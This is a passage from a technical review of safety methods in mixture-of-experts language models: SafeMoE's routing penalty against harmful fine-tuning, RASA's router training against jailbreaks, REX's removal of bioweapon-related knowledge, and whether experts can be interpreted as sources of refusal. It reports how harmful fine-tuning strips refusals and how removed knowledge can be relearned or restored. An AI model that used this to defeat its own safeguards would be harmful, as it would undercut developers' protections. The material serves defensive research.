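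$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{|D|\,L}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(l)}_{\text{original}}(x)\,\big\|\,p^{(l)}(x)\right)$$

where $D$ is the set of harmful instructions, $L$ is the number of layers, and $p^{(l)}(x)$ is the list of routing weights in layer $l$. The KL divergence is zero if the routing has not changed. A further setting makes the penalty concentrate on the highest-weighted experts.

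The table gives the share of responses to harmful instructions that a separate classifier judged unsafe. The first two models trained on 5,000 ordinary examples of dialogue summarisation mixed with 500 harmful examples, and the others trained on 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model | Original | Trained without SafeMoE | Trained with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
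| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |

SafeMoE increased OLMoE's training time by only about 2 per cent, and the first two models lost at most one point on the summarising task. It was less effective when OLMoE was trained to write database queries, with 17 per cent of responses remaining unsafe. Kim and colleagues did not test over-refusal either, so the protected models may refuse more harmless requests.

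### What SafeMoE shows about routing

SafeMoE treats refusal as a property of routing, but the routing probes and Zhang and Li's *RASET* (2026) suggest that much of it lies inside the experts. Still, keeping the routing fixed clearly protected refusal in every model that Kim and colleagues tried.

This may be because the only trainable weights in the main experiments were small additions to the attention blocks, so the router and the experts kept their original weights. Routing could change only if attention changed the vectors that reached the router, and SafeMoE could restore it only by changing those vectors back.

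The penalty therefore protects part of the residual stream as well as the choice of experts. Suppose that a router's weights for one expert have a component of 0.5 along the refusal direction, and that harmful training shrinks the refusal signal from 4 to 1. The expert's score falls by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The penalty pushes the score back up, and restoring the signal is one way to do that. The model may then refuse because the experts receive their old input again, even if the change of experts had never mattered. In gpt-oss-20b, the penalty holds 32 scores in place in each of 24 layers, so it could preserve a refusal signal in many places.

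Two other results that Kim and colleagues offer in support have the same weakness. SafeMoE also worked when they trained all of OLMoE's weights, lowering unsafe responses from 58 to 2 per cent, but the penalty still acts on everything before each router. They also found that routing changes and unsafe responses rose together during training, but both would rise even if neither caused the other.

RASA tests the role of routing more directly, because its second phase trains the router to treat jailbreak prompts like requests that the model refuses. If routing decided refusal, this phase should work by itself. When OLMoE was trained with only this phase, 18 per cent of its responses to scrambled text and 8 per cent of its responses to nested fiction were harmless, both below the original model's rates. Training the experts without the router phase gave rates of 100 and 90 per cent. These results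 count against routing as the main cause of refusal, although the study doesn't report how closely the routing of jailbreak prompts matched that of refused requests in the router-only runs.

Routing can still matter, since ordinary training of all weights lost half or more of its benefit when the original routing was restored. How much of refusal depends on routing may therefore vary with how a developer trained the model.

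Three experiments could decide between the explanations for SafeMoE. The first is to force a model damaged by harmful training to use the original model's expert choices for both the prompt and the response. If refusals return, the changed routing caused their loss; otherwise, the damage lies in what the experts receive or compute. The second is to force the damaged model's expert choices on a model protected by SafeMoE and see whether it stops refusing. The third is to replace SafeMoE's penalty with one that preserves an equal number of residual-stream directions that the router doesn't read. If this protects refusal as well as SafeMoE does, routing has no special role. Kim and colleagues report none of these tests.

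The two methods also act at different depths in the same model. RASA mostly retrained the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers, while SafeMoE worked nearly as well on the upper eight layers as on all 16. Training may therefore strengthen or protect refusal by changing layers that don't produce it.

### Removing knowledge instead of refusing

A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous still has the knowledge, and a successful jailbreak can extract it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026) try to remove the knowledge itself with a method called REX, which stores it in experts that can be removed.

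REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that the router favours more on hazardous text than on general text. It also scales down the originals, which weakens the knowledge they hold. During training, only general text can change the old experts, and only hazardous text can change the new ones. Extra penalties push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. In the biology experiment on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the new experts stayed fixed throughout this training, so REX moved the knowledge by copying it and letting the originals lose it.

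The developer then deletes the new experts and cleans up with RMU, an older method that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. The table shows what each part contributes in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The biology test uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge related to biological weapons, and guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Version | Biology test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
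| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Clean-up of the original model only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| Both | 32.4% | 77.2% |

The clean-up accounts for most of the drop in the biology score. Moving and deleting experts lowers that score by a further 9.2 points and lowers the MMLU score by 4.6 points. Deleting the experts alone leaves most of the knowledge in place, presumably because it is also in the old experts, the shared expert and attention.

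The advantage of moving the knowledge appears in later training. After 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data without life-science material, the model that had only the clean-up rose from 41.6 to 78.8 per cent on the biology test, close to the original model's score. The REX model rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent.

That last figure depends on a step that only the developer can take. Jin and colleagues put the removed experts back before the training and deleted them again afterwards, so that those experts could absorb what the model relearned. When they trained the reduced model without putting the experts back, the figure rose to 63.0 per cent. Anyone who downloads the public version doesn't have the removed experts, so 63.0 per cent is the better guide to what further training would do. The study didn't test deliberate retraining on hazardous text, which would probably restore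 more.

Even so, removing experts, unlike refusal, doesn't require the model to recognise a harmful request, so a jailbreak that hides the purpose of a question is little help if the model no longer has the answer. A developer could also release the reduced model publicly and give the full version to approved researchers. Putting the experts back into the reduced Qwen3.5 model raised its biology score to 80.8 per cent. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which builds on REX, also has the developer keep the removed experts. The developer then needs to protect them from theft, since anyone who has both them and the public model can rebuild the full one.

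The main drawback of removing knowledge is that it affects every user. A model that refuses can still help a medical student and turn down a would-be attacker, at least when it judges the request correctly, while a model without the knowledge can help neither. The ten biology and health subjects in MMLU make up 15 per cent of its questions but account for 57 to 75 per cent of the loss across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested. Removal can also lower scores in other areas. When Jin and colleagues removed knowledge about cyberattacks from Gemma 4, its GSM8K score fell from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent, though later training brought it back to 69.9.

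Removal also requires the developer to identify the dangerous subject in advance and collect text about it. This is feasible for biological weapons, but writing a threatening letter or a fraudulent email requires little more than general writing ability, which no developer would want to delete. Developers still have to rely on refusal for such requests.

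## Whether experts are useful units for interpreting a model

Retraining or deleting selected experts makes most sense if each expert has a role that people can identify. Many experts have recognisable specialities, but these are mostly subjects and patterns of text. Refusal occurs across many subjects and patterns, so labelling every expert in an MoE layer may not show which ones are responsible for it.

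### Superposition and sparse routing

An expert turns its input into a list of intermediate numbers, called neurons, and then combines them into its output. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the model harder to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The network can use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To measure a feature, it takes the component along that feature's direction and replaces negative values with zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three measurements are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half strength. The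 scheme works well when features rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three features, so its activity alone doesn't show which one is present.

Sparse routing might reduce superposition, because features in different experts can't interfere if those experts don't run together. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this on small networks that had to compress and reproduce 100 artificial features. The dense network had 20 dimensions, and the MoE networks divided the same number among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, fewer features shared each dimension. But superposition is useful to a network, so reducing it can make the network less accurate. The dense network reproduced its input more accurately than the MoE networks, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew.

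### Are neurons in experts easier to interpret?

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, including verbs, LaTeX subscripts, loops in code and capital letters.

For each concept, they selected the $k$ neurons (with $k$ between 1 and 64) whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without the concept. They then trained a linear probe on those neurons alone. The model represents a concept cleanly if one neuron is enough to identify it, and spreads it across many neurons if the probe needs dozens.

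The MoE models did better in nearly every comparison, and their lead was largest when the probe used a single neuron. OLMoE beat even OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total parameters and over five times as many active ones. Models with sparser routing also tended to score better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 6 per cent of its experts on each token, did better than Mixtral, which runs 25 per cent.

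Some of the MoE models' lead may come from having more neurons to search, because Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any layer or expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million expert neurons (6,144 × 768), while the dense Qwen3-4B has about 350,000 neurons. OLMoE has three times as many as OLMo-7B. The best of 4.7 million neurons will probably match a concept more closely than the best of 350,000, even if the typical neuron matches no better. The number of neurons can't easily explain the difference between MoE models, though, since Mixtral has 3.7 million and still scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

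The probes also had an easier task in the MoE models, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. If the router has already separated code from prose, a neuron only has to distinguish loops from other code. The scores therefore reflect the router's sorting as well as the neurons. None of the 58 concepts concerns harm or refusal.

### Labelling whole experts

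Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, an expert with 768 neurons could still represent 768 unrelated concepts. Herbst and colleagues expect experts to be coherent because the router sends each one a restricted set of related tokens. Lasy and colleagues argue that training can instead favor putting unrelated features in the same expert, because they rarely occur together and so interfere least with each other.

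Herbst and colleagues used a language model to label every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they collected the passages where it changed the residual stream the most, as measured by the size of its weighted output, $g_i \lVert E_i \rVert$. The language model wrote a one-sentence label from 20 of these passages and the words that the expert's output promoted. It then had to use the label to pick out 10 more of that expert's passages from a set that also contained 10 from other experts.

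Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. Many were narrow, such as "closes LaTeX brackets" for an expert in OLMoE and "administrative geography of Iran" for one in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in precise tasks, and that neither broad subjects nor individual tokens describe them well.

The labels did much worse in a stricter test by Lasy and colleagues. They chose 15 passages in which the router sent at least one token to the expert, and mixed them with 85 others. The 15 were not limited to passages where the expert was most active. The researchers also told the scoring model to reject loose matches. Labels from Herbst and colleagues' method had average F1 scores of 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE.

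Some of that drop comes from the new mix of passages. A label that fits 90 per cent of an expert's passages and 10 per cent of other passages has an F1 score of 0.9 when the two groups are the same size, but 0.73 when the expert's passages make up 15 per cent of the total. The rest of the drop suggests that the labels describe what an expert does when it is most active and omit much of what it does otherwise. Descriptions that Lasy and colleagues built from 45 features per expert scored 0.49 and 0.60.

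Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels predict an expert's behaviour on new text. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they generated sentences from the label alone, each with a target word that the expert should promote. In most cases the expert ranked among the top eight contributors to that word. Only eight experts run on each token, so this ranking shows little more than that the router picked the expert. Being picked is still good evidence for the label, because an average expert has only a 12.5 per cent chance of running. But they didn't remove any experts to see whether the target words became less likely.

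A label can also describe the topic of the passages used to label an expert instead of the expert's function. Passages about Murphy's Law and Socrates led the labelling model to label one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B as responding to philosophical, legal or logical propositions, but the expert seems to respond to explanations and causal reasoning on any subject. An expert that contributes to refusal could similarly be labelled "computer security" if the passages it responds to most strongly are about hacking. The passages came from a general collection of web pages, papers and code, which probably contains few chatbot refusals, so the method would probably miss a refusal expert even if one existed.

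### Syntax, subject and meaning

Early evidence suggested that experts don't specialise by subject. Jiang and colleagues examined three layers of Mixtral in 2024 and found that the model routed ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers to its experts in very similar proportions. Syntax had a clearer effect on routing. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts in the first and last layers.

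*Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) later found that meaning also affects which experts a model uses. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models on about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, either in the same sense or in different senses. The two sentences in a pair shared fewer experts when the senses differed. The effect was largest in DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. Sentences that use a word in different senses usually also differ in subject, so the test doesn't separate the effect of word sense from the effect of subject.

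Olson and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 has experts for particular ways of reasoning, such as doubting a plan. Specialization of this kind would be closer to a purpose, and so to refusal. But the router often chose the same experts for "Wait" and "hypothesis" as for "reactor" and "microscope". All the text came from one simulated laboratory task, so these may be the experts the router chose most often for that text, whatever the word.

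A much more detailed map comes from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the expert output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features for each layer. Since the layer's expert output is a weighted sum, the activation of any active feature splits exactly into one part per expert:

$$f = b + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i \,(w \cdot E_i)$$

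Here $w$ is the feature's direction in the encoder and $b$ is a constant. In layer 30, one expert supplied on average 51 per cent of the positive contributions to an active feature, although the highest router weight averaged only 23 per cent. Router weights therefore understate how much a feature depends on a single expert.

Zhuo and colleagues labelled each expert by the features it dominates, meaning those of which it supplies at least 20 per cent on average. A language model then sorted the 128 experts in layer 30 into 11 groups. The largest were computing (28 experts), text form, such as punctuation and document structure (21), and mathematics and reasoning (20). For one expert, 87 per cent of the sampled features concerned Java, compared with 2 per cent for other experts.

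The finding by Zhuo and colleagues seems to conflict with that of Lasy and colleagues, who found that each expert's features fall into about 11 unrelated groups. But Lasy and colleagues studied features that predict when the router picks an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues studied what experts contribute once they run. An expert could run on many kinds of token and have a large effect on only a few. Qwen3-30B-A3B also has more experts per layer than gpt-oss-20b or OLMoE, so its experts could have narrower roles. The Java expert is one of the clearest cases of a narrow role, and another expert in the same layer combines algorithms with muscle fitness.

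In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two sides. For each of nine kinds of text, they identified the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most, and they did this in six models. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Neurons specific to one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons for other kinds. A router can therefore send mathematical text to some experts more than others even though no expert handles only mathematics.

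Task format also mattered. Multiple-choice and free-text tasks in the same category shared only 35 per cent of their top neurons on average. Refusals are usually short and apologetic, while compliant answers are often long and structured, so a comparison between them could reflect differences in format as well as refusal.

### Why refusal may have no expert of its own

Harmful requests can be about chemistry, computing, finance or almost anything else. Suppose a layer has six experts, each handling a different subject. Each expert adds 2.0 along the refusal direction when a request in its subject is harmful, and nothing when the request is harmless. Labels such as "chemistry" and "finance" would be accurate for these experts, and none would deserve the label "refusal", even though one of them supplies the layer's whole refusal signal on any harmful request in these subjects.

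Masking the chemistry expert would affect only harmful requests about chemistry. If all six subjects were equally common in the test set, at most a sixth of refusals would disappear, and the expert would look unimportant. On a test set of only chemistry requests, the same expert could look like the source of all refusal.

Zhuo and colleagues' measure could miss this arrangement. Each of the six experts would supply 17 per cent of the refusal feature on average, which is below the measure's 20 per cent cut-off. The feature would then have no dominant expert, like 13.6 per cent of the features in layer 30. But an autoencoder with a million features might split refusal into one feature per subject, each with a dominant expert. The same computation can look spread out or concentrated, depending on how finely the features divide it.

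The example is hypothetical, but it fits the routing results for gpt-oss-20b, where the choice of experts depended more on the request than on whether the model refused. Zhuo and colleagues did not study refusal, but their formula would also work with a refusal direction in place of $w$. Sorting the results by subject would show whether different experts supply the signal for different subjects.

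### Choosing a unit

Experts are only one of the units that an analyst can choose, and each has blind spots.

| Unit | What it could show about refusal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Which separable parts of a layer contribute | Attention's contribution, and the expert's other roles |
| Neuron | Contributions from within experts that have mixed roles | Signals spread thinly over many neurons |
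| Direction | The total signal, whichever parts produced it | Which parts produced it |
| Learned sparse feature | The content and grounds that lead to a refusal | Whatever the autoencoder reconstructs badly or splits up |
| Path across layers | Whether refusals use a different sequence of experts | Signals that don't change the router's choices |

The case for paths comes from Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*. Because a router is linear, they can divide the vector $h$ that reaches it into two parts at right angles:

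$$h = h_{\text{visible}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

where $R$ is the router's matrix. Only the visible part affects the scores. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part has at most 32 of the vector's 2,880 dimensions, one for each expert in the layer. A refusal signal outside those dimensions can't change which experts run in that layer, but it still reaches every chosen expert as part of its input. It may change the routing later, because the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert about 65 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the visible part.

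Ye and colleagues then grouped tokens by path, the sequence of a token's top experts across nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens on the same path often had related meanings, even across languages, such as English and Chinese words for "exhibition" and "overseas". They conclude that the path is the natural unit for interpreting an MoE model.

With 32 experts and nine layers, however, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one are likely to be similar in some way. When the team clustered tokens by the blind part of the vector instead, at least 95 per cent of the groups were also interpretable, but those groups mostly repeated a single word, while groups based on the visible part averaged 4.3 different tokens out of 10. The paths seem to capture something more abstract than the word itself, but not necessarily a purpose. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026)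 found paths for punctuation, people's names and verbs such as "said".

Paths look unpromising for studying refusal in gpt-oss-20b, since refusals and compliant answers to the same request use nearly the same experts. Following only the top expert also ignores the other three, which have almost as much weight. A path could still reveal a small change that recurs in several layers, which counting experts separately in each layer would miss.

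Combining units may work better than choosing one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced a handful of computations through two Qwen MoE models. Within a layer, two experts accounted for more than half of the routed experts' influence. But a single expert seemed to serve several unrelated features, each through a few of its neurons. For refusal, an analyst could measure the total signal with a direction, split it by expert, and split the largest contributions by neuron. Both models were base models without chat training, so the study couldn't show what such an analysis would find for refusal.

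Another option is to build models with much smaller experts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used experts so small that each can write along only one direction. Strengthening or suppressing an expert changed the model's output in line with the expert's label. An expert in a current large model contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, so one label is much less likely to describe everything it does.

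### Testing whether an expert controls refusal

Labels and routing counts are observations, while a claim that an expert controls refusal is about what happens when someone changes that expert. Engmann and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers have confused the two before, for example by treating attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. Tests later showed that the weights didn't predict the effect of changing the corresponding inputs. A convincing claim about a refusal expert should pass at least six tests.

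1. **Matched topics.** The expert's role should differ between harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and with similar wording.
2. **All active experts.** The analysis should include every expert that runs on a token, not only the one with the highest weight.
3. **Random controls.** Changing the expert should have a clearly larger effect than changing random experts from the same layer that run about as often. This requires many random draws, since one could be unusual.
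4. **The baseline.** Researchers should subtract the compliance rate of the unmodified model.
5. **Incoherent outputs.** Gibberish and evasive text should count neither as refusals nor as answers.
6. **Harmless requests.** The model should still answer these normally when the expert is disabled. If the claim is that the expert is sufficient for refusal, strengthening it should make the model refuse them.

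These tests can change a result greatly. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers 10. With one expert masked, it refuses only 40, an apparent effect of 50 points. But 25 of the other 60 outputs are incoherent, so the model answers 35 requests, 25 more than before. If masking a random expert raises the number of answers by 7 on average, only 18 points are specific to the chosen expert. If 1 in 5 random experts has an effect at least as large as the chosen one, even those 18 points are weak evidence.

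An expert that passes all six tests may still not be a "refusal expert". Lasy and colleagues note that such experiments show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, which may be a small fraction of what it does. To find out whether it is, researchers would also have to measure what else changes when they disable the expert, on ordinary text as well as on requests.
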